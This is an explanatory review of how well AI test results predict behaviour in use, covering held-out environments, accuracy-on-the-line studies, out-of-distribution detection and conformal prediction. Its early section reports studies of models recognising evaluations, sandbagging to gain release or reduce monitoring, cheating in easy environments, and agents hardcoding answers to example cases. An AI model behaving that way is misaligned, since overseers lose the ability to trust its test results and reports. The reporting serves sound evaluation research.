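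The paper attributes this partly to the complicated relation between a task and the safe way of doing it. Suppose an agent has learned to delete old files and now has to close old accounts. An unsafe agent needs only one rule for both tasks, which is to remove whatever the user names. A safe agent has learned to check for a backup before deleting a file, but before closing an account it has to check whether anyone still uses it. It may be cautious in the new task without knowing what to check.

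*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that larger, more capable models behaved more safely in one training environment but exploited another more harmfully. Details such as the role the instructions gave the model could reverse the effect. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

*ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which agents' safety training persisted through later training to make them more helpful. Because this finding concerns the same kind of agent after more training, it doesn't show that safety carries over from chat to agent tasks.

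### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness affects every inference from how a model behaves in tests to how it will behave in use, including tests of agents in realistic surroundings. The problem resembles that of the red pixel in the cat and dog photographs. If every test contains signs that it is a test, and real tasks don't, then no number of tests will show how a model behaves without those signs, because good results would fit both a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when the signs are present.

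The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. A model may also sandbag, deliberately doing worse on a test of ability. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses sandbagging as a way a model could improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

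Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The study compared six models' results on a test of whether a model respects warnings with the same models' behaviour in similar cases from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, which is the less expected direction. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 23% of real cases.

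The models succeeded in 61% of runs when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose of the test as respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 23% when their reasoning wrongly identified it as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because a warning then looked like something to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones, so other differences may account for part of the gap.

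In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Anthropic models in an environment that made cheating easy, with and without one added sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, and comes from one environment. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which would affect even a model that had already recognised the test.

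Models seem to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at spotting artificial data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a newer model may detect a test environment that an older one did not. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

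Counting how often a model mentions a test may miss cases where it recognises one without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Its AUC was above 0.7 for every model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but this alone doesn't prove that the information affects their behaviour. The classifier may also have picked up differences in style or subject.

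Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic but acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. Records of real use, like those that Hsu and Arnesen examined, largely avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. However, these records become available only after people start using the model, and they cover only the kinds of task people have already given it.

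## Testing performance in conditions not yet met

Records of real use come too late for someone deciding whether to start using a model. But a hospital considering buying a network for reading X-rays can ask how well the network did at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. How much the buyer can learn from the answer depends mostly on the number of such hospitals.

### Counting hospitals instead of patients

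Suppose a network passes a trial at each of five new hospitals by finding at least 90% of pneumonia cases. If it would fail at a share p of all hospitals, the probability of five passes in a row is (1 − p)⁵, which drops to 5% at about p = 45%. Five passes therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 45% on the share of hospitals where the network would fail. (The 3/n bound would give 60%, but it is a rough approximation for small n.) Getting the bound below 5% requires 59 hospitals without a failure.

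This bound is the same whether each hospital supplied 200 patients or 200,000. More patients at a hospital only make it clearer whether the network really passed there.

The same is true of average accuracy. Suppose the network is right 85% of the time on average, and its accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If k hospitals supply n patients each, the variance of the measured average is roughly

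0.10²/k + (0.85 × 0.15)/(kn)

With 1,000 patients from each of five hospitals, the standard error of the average accuracy is 4.50 points. A million patients from each would lower it only to 4.47, but spreading the original 5,000 patients over 50 hospitals would lower it to 1.5. Even if the average were known exactly, accuracy at the next hospital could easily be ten points below it.

These calculations assume that the hospitals are a random sample of those where the network might be used. In practice, hospitals that take part in studies are probably larger and better equipped than most. A network that fails at one hospital may also fail at others that use the same brand of scanner, in which case five such hospitals provide less evidence than five independent ones. By this standard, the pneumonia networks that did worse in Indiana had been tested on a sample of one.

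### Held-out environments and stress tests

Developers usually split a dataset at random into a training set and a test set. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that such a split can leave the same artefact in both sets, so a model can score well without the competence people attribute to it. The remedy is to test models on whole environments kept out of the training data. For example, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested wildlife classifiers on camera sites missing from the training data. They also trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018.

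The choice of test environment can determine the result. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that, in the coloured-digits test, standard methods did well in the two environments where colour usually matches the label and badly in the one where it usually contradicts it. A developer who held out only one of the first two would have missed this failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several environments, rather than only one as researchers typically do.

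Environments that a model hasn't seen are also getting harder to find. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that older test sets were strictly new in style to networks trained on one standard photo collection. A model trained on images from across the web has probably seen sketches and cartoons, so a good score on sketches no longer shows that it can cope with a new style.

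A stress test changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes two such tests, using hair colour in photographs of faces. If everyone in the training photographs has black hair and everyone in the test photographs has grey hair, the network becomes less certain of its answers. If hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the test reverses that correlation, the network gives the opposite answer.

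Fokoué simulated a reversal of this kind. Colour agreed with the label in 98% of training cases and only 2% of test cases. The accuracy of a model trained in the ordinary way fell from nearly 99% on the training cases to 14% on the test cases, while a rule that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Such a drop is strong evidence that the model relied on colour, but it doesn't predict accuracy in use, because few real changes reverse a pairing so completely. The same caution applies to *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), in which the best model that handles both images and text scored 37.9% on a test designed around shortcuts.

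Passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. *OoD Bench* (2022) divided common benchmarks into two groups by their dominant type of distribution shift, and found that methods that were strong on one type had limitations on the other. Stress tests show which factor caused a failure, but only for factors someone thought to test. Testing a model on data from a hospital left out of training exposes it to differences nobody listed, but a failure there doesn't show which difference mattered.

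### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that a model's accuracy in familiar conditions often predicts its accuracy in new ones, which is useful because testing in new conditions is expensive. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy in both conditions. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often lay close to a straight line.

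The line is clearest after each accuracy is converted into a z-value. This is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

| New conditions | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, collected again in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
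| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| New camera-trap sites, networks first trained on other photographs | 66 | 0.881 |
| New camera-trap sites, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer or on more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

The line usually runs below the diagonal on which old and new accuracy would be equal. If its slope is 0.7 and it passes through zero, a model with 84% accuracy in the old conditions gets 76% in the new ones, and a model with 97.7% gets 92%. A good fit is therefore a reason to expect the better model to remain better, but not to remain as accurate as before. To find the line, someone still has to label new cases and test a few models on them.

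For the everyday photographs, people do about equally well on the old and new sets. Networks trained on a different photo collection instead of the old set still did worse on the new set, but their performance dropped less. Miller and colleagues infer that the drop comes partly from a bias towards the old set and partly from the new pictures being harder for current methods.

They also offer a simple theory of why the points form a line. In this theory, the cases of two types form two round clouds in a space with d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with a spread of σ.

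1. A linear rule that classifies cases along a direction θ of length 1 has a z-value of θ·μ/σ in the old conditions.
2. In the new conditions, the centres move towards each other by a factor α and also move a distance β along a random direction Δ. The spread grows by a factor γ. The new z-value is (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ).
3. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is only about 1/√d. The second term nearly disappears, and the new z-value is about α/γ times the old one.

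Step 3 requires the change to be unrelated to whatever the rule relies on. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that destroys the pattern. Even without an adversary, if a rule relies on the background and the backgrounds change, the change lies along the rule's own direction, and the second term may be large.

### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues themselves found several exceptions to this pattern. In one task, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Adding random noise to everyday photographs also weakened the pattern, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the photographs, as the researchers'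 theory predicts.

Wrong labels can even reverse the line, so that networks with higher accuracy in the old conditions tend to have lower accuracy in the new ones. For *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label, and gave each image a wrong label with probability one half. The line reversed among networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. It still rose if the labels were correct, or if training stopped before the network had fit all the wrong ones, so the regional clue alone wasn't enough to reverse it.

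To fit a mislabelled picture, a network has to use incidental details that distinguish it from similar pictures with correct labels. Each detail may have little weight, but the weights can add up. Suppose a picture scores +2, where any score above zero means a correct classification, and the network gives each of many irrelevant details a weight of 0.01. If a new camera shifts every detail by 1 in the unfavourable direction, 100 details lower the score to +1, and 300 lower it to −1. In simulations with wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that more training data improved accuracy in the old conditions but reduced it in the new ones, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

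In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that most popular benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids shortcuts, because their results follow a strong upward line. If models differ only in how much they rely on the background, those that rely on it more do better in the old conditions and worse where the backgrounds are swapped, so the line slopes down. A strong upward line therefore suggests that a benchmark's new conditions probably left the shortcuts intact. This would weaken the finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that special methods do no better than plain training, since such benchmarks could hardly have shown a benefit.

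The argument seems right about what these benchmarks can measure. But if classifiers that are more accurate at old camera sites also tend to be more accurate at new ones, an ecologist still has good reason to choose the more accurate classifier, whatever it relies on. It would also be a mistake to accept only benchmarks without this correlation and then cite them as proof that shortcuts usually cause harm. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change a pairing without a researcher choosing the outcome.

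Even when the overall line slopes upward, the trend can also run the other way within some groups of cases. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 95% on the 70% of cases that are easy and lowers it from 60% to 45% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 80%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to find such groups by selecting test cases on which models with higher accuracy in the old conditions do worse. At one camera site, accuracy in the old and new conditions correlated at 0.89 over all the photographs and −0.77 over a selected 16% of them. The selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 over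 a selected 77%.

The program searched for negative correlations, so finding some isn't surprising. To guard against chance findings, Salaudeen and colleagues checked the selected cases on models not used in the search. Randomly selected cases still showed a strong positive correlation. But a correlation describes the direction of a trend, not its size. If the better models lose two points on 77% of X-rays and gain 20 on the rest, they are still about three points better overall. The result is a good reason to report accuracy separately for groups such as infrared photographs, but it is a weaker reason to expect a large loss.

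### Estimates without labels

Inputs from new conditions are often easier to collect than to label. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays on file, but a radiologist has to read each one before anyone can grade the network's answers. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases.

One method uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Suppose a model is right in 90% of old cases, and its confidence exceeds 0.7 in 90% of them. The engineer takes 0.7 as the threshold. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.7 in only 75% of new cases, she estimates that it is right in 75% of them.

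Another method compares two models' answers on new cases. Where the answers differ, at least one model is wrong, so if the models disagree on 20% of cases, their average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because both models can make the same mistake. Sanyal and colleagues cite research showing that agreement between networks, like their accuracy, tends to follow a line when results in new conditions are plotted against results in old ones. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line may serve as a guide to the accuracy line.

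Both methods fail on the small model that learned to tell cows from camels mainly by the background. It classified every training photograph correctly with 99.3% confidence, so a confidence threshold of 90% matches its training accuracy. It also calls a cow on sand a camel with 98.2% confidence, which is above the threshold, so its estimated accuracy on swapped backgrounds is 100% when its true accuracy is 0%. A second model with the same shortcut would agree with it every time, so comparing their predictions would not reveal the errors either.

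*ODP Bench* (2025) compared many such estimates with the true results. Most of them ranked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes. A likely reason is that blur or noise makes a model less accurate and less confident, while a change of hospital can reduce its accuracy without affecting its confidence.

Every method, however clever, has to assume something that the new inputs can't confirm, such as that confidence means the same in the new conditions as in the old ones. As with the odd and even numbers, the same unlabelled data can occur whether the model's answers are right or wrong. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about hidden causes and personal traits.

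Labelling a few cases is usually better. If a radiologist reads 100 randomly chosen X-rays from the new hospital and the network classifies 80 of them correctly, its estimated accuracy there is 80%, give or take about eight percentage points. That estimate doesn't depend on how the network's confidence scores are interpreted.

### From a score to a claim about use

People rarely want to know only how a model did on a test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to psychological tests, where a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. They write this as

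M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. If the claim is only that the model will do equally well on more cases from the same source, three assumptions are enough. The test data must be independent of the model, the i.i.d. assumption must hold, and there must be enough cases. A claim about a different task, or about a general ability such as "image classification", requires more.

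One procedure, adapted from educational testing, has four steps. Researchers state a claim, list the conditions under which the score would support it, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the claim to fit the evidence. For example, the claim might be that a network can detect collapsed lungs in an emergency department. One condition is that the network's score does not depend on chest tubes, which are used to treat collapsed lungs. Researchers can check this with a stress test on X-rays without tubes. If the network fails, the evidence supports using it only for patients who have already been treated and so don't need the network to detect the problem.

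Drawing conclusions from low scores also requires assumptions. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, every model was poor at predicting how young people's lives would turn out, and researchers asked whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, one has to rule out other explanations, such as too few cases or missing information, before concluding that they are.

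Mukundan and colleagues apply similar ideas to decisions about people. They distinguish construct validity (whether the output measures what people say it does), internal validity (whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied) and external validity (whether that support extends to the people and setting where the system will be used). In one of their examples, a system accurately predicts how long employees will stay, and an employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence. The forecast doesn't measure diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions. Firms observe performance mainly for the people they hired, so a system's accuracy on past employees is little evidence of its accuracy on the kinds of applicants they used to reject.

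A better-supported example is the detection of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs in the retina, and a network's diagnoses have closely matched those of specialists. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as support for detection, but they would require further tests before a particular clinic uses the result to decide on referrals.

They propose that institutions prepare a Validity Case for consequential decisions, setting out the claim, the evidence, the permitted uses and what will happen if the justification fails. The EU's AI Act and guidance from the US standards agency NIST already contain parts of this. The document gives an outside reviewer specific assumptions to test, though it can't make them true. For language models, it should include the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

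### Agents that work on the examples

Customers often infer that a product does what they asked for because it works on their examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this inference. A coding agent, the builder, receives a written requirement and two example cases. It has to build another agent for a job such as translating scientific PDFs, and it can test its work on the examples before delivery. The researchers then run the finished agent on six unseen cases, which also cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

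Five builders attempted ten such tasks in 50 runs. In 11 of these, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but these agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. The best builder averaged 19.1 over all ten tasks. The builders included GPT-5.6 Sol but not newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

Not all of this gap is overfitting, in which a builder fits its agent to the examples instead of the requirement. One of the 11 agents contained fixed answers to its two examples. But in 58% of all the unseen cases the researchers traced, the agent broke a basic rule of the test, nearly always by crashing or running out of time. The unseen cases were also deliberately broader than the examples.

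A separate group of tasks gives cleaner evidence, because the examples and the unseen cases came from the same pool. Builders who had to improve a working agent gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the unseen cases. One builder made its agent look for keywords and follow ready-made instructions for the types of task in the examples. The agent gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the unseen cases.

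More examples helped only up to a point. For PDF translation, the average score on unseen cases was 0 with no examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For turning documents into slides, it was 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. These averages come from only three builds each, so the last drop may be chance. Reading the code was no substitute for running it, since agents that scored zero on unseen cases got an average of 44.2 in a code review by a language model, and the others got 45.8. (These averages leave out the weakest builder, which was lowest on both measures.)

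Results also varied when the same builder repeated the same task. On one task, to add features to a tutoring program, three builds by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A customer who tested only the third would have good evidence about that build but very little about the builder's next one.

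## Recognising unfamiliar cases and stating uncertainty

Even a customer who tests a build thoroughly will later give it cases unlike any in the test. During use, a detector can flag an unfamiliar case for a person to handle, or another method can let the model handle the case and estimate how far off its answer may be.

A detector scores each input and flags it as unfamiliar if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar cases. Suppose it also accepts 60% of unfamiliar ones, and 100 of the next 10,000 cases are unfamiliar. It then flags 40 unfamiliar cases and 495 familiar ones, so only about one in 13 flagged cases is unfamiliar.

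### Confidence, distance and density

The simplest score is the model's confidence in its own answer. The small model that learned to tell cows from camels mainly by the background answered "cow" with 62% confidence for a cow on plain grey. For a tractor on grass, the animal signal is 0 and the background signal is +3, so the model's score is 4.5 and it answers "cow" with 98.9% confidence. Any threshold that accepts the cow also accepts the tractor. The model has to divide 100% between "cow" and "camel", so it has no output for a picture that shows neither.

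Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment can fix this. A detector must determine whether an input comes from a different source, but confidence measures how sure a model is about which of its known labels fits. The researchers tested models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The models had low confidence on familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct. Scores based on confidence barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The models were as confident on unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

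Another score uses the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from each input before its final step. The score measures how far this list is from the typical list for the nearest class. But a network learns only the differences it needs for its task. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' lists overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the distance score had an AUC of 0.537.

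Even if the network represents the relevant difference, the distance can hide it. Suppose the list contains 100 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs. The squared distance from the centre then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If unfamiliar inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of the numbers, their squared distance averages 109, well within the normal range. Checking the shifted number alone would identify most of them. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse for others.

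A third score estimates density, which is how probable an input is under the training distribution. An accurate density doesn't always make the best detector, although density seems closer than the other scores to what detection requires. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact familiar curve flags inputs far from 0 on either side and has an AUC of 0.86. A detector that uses a badly wrong model, with the familiar curve centred far to the left of 0, flags the inputs furthest to the right and has an AUC of 0.92.

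Li and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that density is also the wrong measure. The relevant measure is how much more probable the input is under some other source, and the familiar data contain no information about other sources. Their point is correct, but the absurd model scores higher only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie on the right. If those inputs were centred at −2, its AUC would be 0.08, while the accurate curve's would still be 0.86. An accurate density is therefore a reasonable choice when we don't know what the unfamiliar cases will look like.

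However, the density of a case depends on the scale used to measure it. If parcel weights are spread evenly between 1 and 10 kilograms, every weight in that range has the same density. On a logarithmic scale, a 10-kilogram parcel has ten times the density of a 1-kilogram one, so a detector that flags low-density cases would flag the light parcels first.

### Training a model to expect the unfamiliar

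Engineers can add a label for "anything else" and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network correctly gave bottles and cans the "anything else" label but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

A related method trains the model to be unsure about a large set of outside examples. In one experiment, this improved detection on most of the test collections but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the model should have been able to classify.

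Engineers also compare several models, or plausible settings of one model's parameters, and treat disagreement as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. As the amount of familiar data grows, the plausible settings become more alike and disagree less, even about inputs that are still unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that this kind of detection got worse with more training data. Larger models trained on more varied pictures did better, but the improvement was slow. Even with the largest model, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not separate the two perfectly using the model's internal representation, and its AUC was more than five points below 100%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might have found further differences.

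### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Users most want to know whether the model's answer is wrong, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not tell them. Suppose a network that has never seen X-rays from a certain hospital reads 1,000 of them and gets 850 right. A perfect detector flags all 1,000 because they come from a new source, so a radiologist has to read every one, including the 850 the network got right. The detector also doesn't flag any of the errors the network makes on X-rays from its old hospital. Li and colleagues conclude that for mild changes, such as a new hospital or a noisy image, people usually want a model that still works well rather than one that flags the change.

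This argument also makes confidence look better than it did as a detector. Low confidence on a familiar picture with several objects is a mistake if the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs, but it is useful if the aim is to find doubtful answers. Confidence still fails on the tractor, as it did on the cow on sand.

The same distinction matters in a test by Li and colleagues. They used BART, a language model from 2020, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of these pairs, the confidence scores also accepted over 95% of pairs from a collection called SNLI and over 92% from another called QNLI, so they were close to useless for detecting unfamiliar data. This may do little harm for SNLI, where the task is the same and only the sentences differ, because the model may well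 answer correctly. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model's three labels don't fit that task, so accepting those pairs is a real failure.

BART is tiny by today's standards, so these figures don't show how well detectors work on current chatbots. It is often unclear what should count as unfamiliar to a chatbot, because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained.

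### When detection can be learned

Detectors work well on some benchmarks, and *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines what makes detection possible. It considers a learner that sees only familiar cases in training and must later classify familiar cases and flag unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough data, can get arbitrarily close to the best rule in its hypothesis class in every situation under consideration.

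Learning to detect unfamiliar cases generally fails if they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are the numbers 1 to 10 and unfamiliar ones are 6 to 15, with each number equally common within its group. If 10% of all cases are unfamiliar, the detector should accept the numbers from 6 to 10, because accepting them gives an error rate of 5% and flagging them gives 45%. If 90% of cases are unfamiliar, the two error rates are reversed, so it should flag them. The training data are identical in both situations, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

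Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, detection remains unlearnable for any class of finite VC dimension even when the two groups are separate, although a finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning from one source. An unfamiliar case can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones without being one of them, as the even numbers lay between the odd ones in the earlier example. For standard neural networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible photographs that the result has little practical value.

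They also show that, if only finitely many distributions of familiar data are possible, detection is learnable exactly when the class contains, for each distribution, a single rule that is nearly the best both on familiar cases and on every possible kind of unfamiliar case. This can hold when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUC and advise against expecting any detector to work everywhere.

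Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, where they let the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Separation alone is still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance apart, or if they are separate and one group has a smooth density. Their algorithm rejects an input if any situation compatible with the data would make it unfamiliar.

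Suppose a firm knows that unfamiliar parcels always differ from familiar ones by more than 2 kilograms, and has logged familiar parcels of 5, 6 and 9 kilograms. The algorithm accepts everything from 3 to 11 kilograms and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar parcel, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the log grows. The weak point is the 2-kilogram figure, because a log of familiar parcels doesn't show how much unfamiliar ones differ in weight.

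### Intervals from 99 earlier errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, turns a model's single answer into a range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen frequency. It doesn't determine whether a case is familiar. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a fast version called split conformal prediction.

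Suppose the courier firm has a model that predicts when a parcel will arrive and wants intervals that are right 90% of the time.

1. An engineer trains the model on old parcels and then leaves it unchanged.
2. She runs it on 99 other parcels, 90 to town and nine to the country, and notes how many minutes each prediction was off. These are the calibration scores. The largest error in town is 25 minutes. The country errors are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 120 minutes.
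3. She sorts the scores and takes the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, counting from the smallest. (If the result isn't a whole number, she rounds up.) The 90th score is 25 minutes.
4. For each new parcel, she gives an interval of 25 minutes on either side of the predicted time.

The guarantee requires only that the 99 old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the limit exactly when at most 89 of the old scores are smaller. This means its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

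The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how accurate it is. A model that always predicted noon would get the same guarantee, but its intervals might cover most of the working day. The number of scores matters more. With eight scores, the required position is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so no finite interval has the guarantee.

For a classifier, the interval becomes a list of labels. The score can be 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label, and the list contains every label whose score is within the limit. A long list indicates uncertainty. But the list can include only labels the model was trained on, so the tractor would probably still get the one-item list "cow".

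The 90% is an average over all parcels. In this example, the intervals contain almost every town arrival and almost no country arrival, which averages to about 90%. A country customer who is told "90%" would be badly misled. The engineer could calibrate the country parcels separately. With nine scores, the limit is the ninth smallest (0.9 × 10 = 9), which is the largest country error, 120 minutes. Country customers then get their own 90% guarantee, but the interval is four hours wide.

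The average also includes variation in which calibration parcels are drawn. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) states that coverage holds on average over many repeated experiments. An engineer who draws one set of 99 scores and keeps using it may therefore have long-run coverage anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

### Weighting after a known shift

Before Christmas, when half of all parcels go to the country, intervals of 25 minutes on either side of the prediction are right only about half the time. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this with importance weighting. Each country parcel gets a weight of 5 and each town parcel 5/9, as before.

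Suppose the next parcel is going to the country. The 90 town scores have a total weight of 50, the nine country scores 45, and the new parcel 5. The new parcel's error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. The limit is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90 out of 100. The town scores supply 50 and the eight smallest country scores supply 40, so the limit is 80 minutes. A parcel to town gets the same limit. These intervals contain nearly all town arrivals and eight out of ten country arrivals, which is 90% overall.

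The repair makes the calibration data less informative. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of unweighted scores by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 99 scores are equivalent to 95²/252.8, or about 36, unweighted ones. If the new parcel's own weight were more than a tenth of the total, no finite limit would be large enough, and the method's prediction would have to include every possible time.

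Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from wing sections. They knew the correct weights because they had shifted the test cases artificially. They repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target of 90%.

| Test cases | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted | 90.8% |

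Weighting brought average coverage back to its target, but coverage varied more between trials because the effective number of scores was smaller.

In practice someone has to estimate the weights from many new inputs, which need no labels. The guarantee also holds only for covariate shift within the support of the old inputs, so it doesn't cover the island where the firm has never delivered, or a depot that now dispatches every parcel a day late. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* adds that the new distribution must not depend on the training data. For example, that condition fails if the firm uses the model's predictions to decide which parcels to accept.

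Other versions correct for other changes, such as label shift, in which outcomes change in frequency but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits that version to Podkopaev and Ramdas. All of these versions require some knowledge of what has changed, which an engineer who calibrates a chatbot on test questions may not have. If the chatbot recognises the questions as a test and behaves differently, its test scores aren't exchangeable with those from real use, and she can't calculate weights to correct for the difference.

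### Adjusting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no knowledge of the change, because their method reacts to its own errors. It replaces the fixed error rate α (10% in the example) with a setting αₜ that moves after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ means a wider interval. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

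Suppose roadworks suddenly make arrivals less predictable. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the firm keeps using the same 99 scores. At each step, it takes the score in position (1 − αₜ) × 99, rounded up.

| Parcel | Setting αₜ | Interval | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±25 minutes | 40 minutes | Miss |
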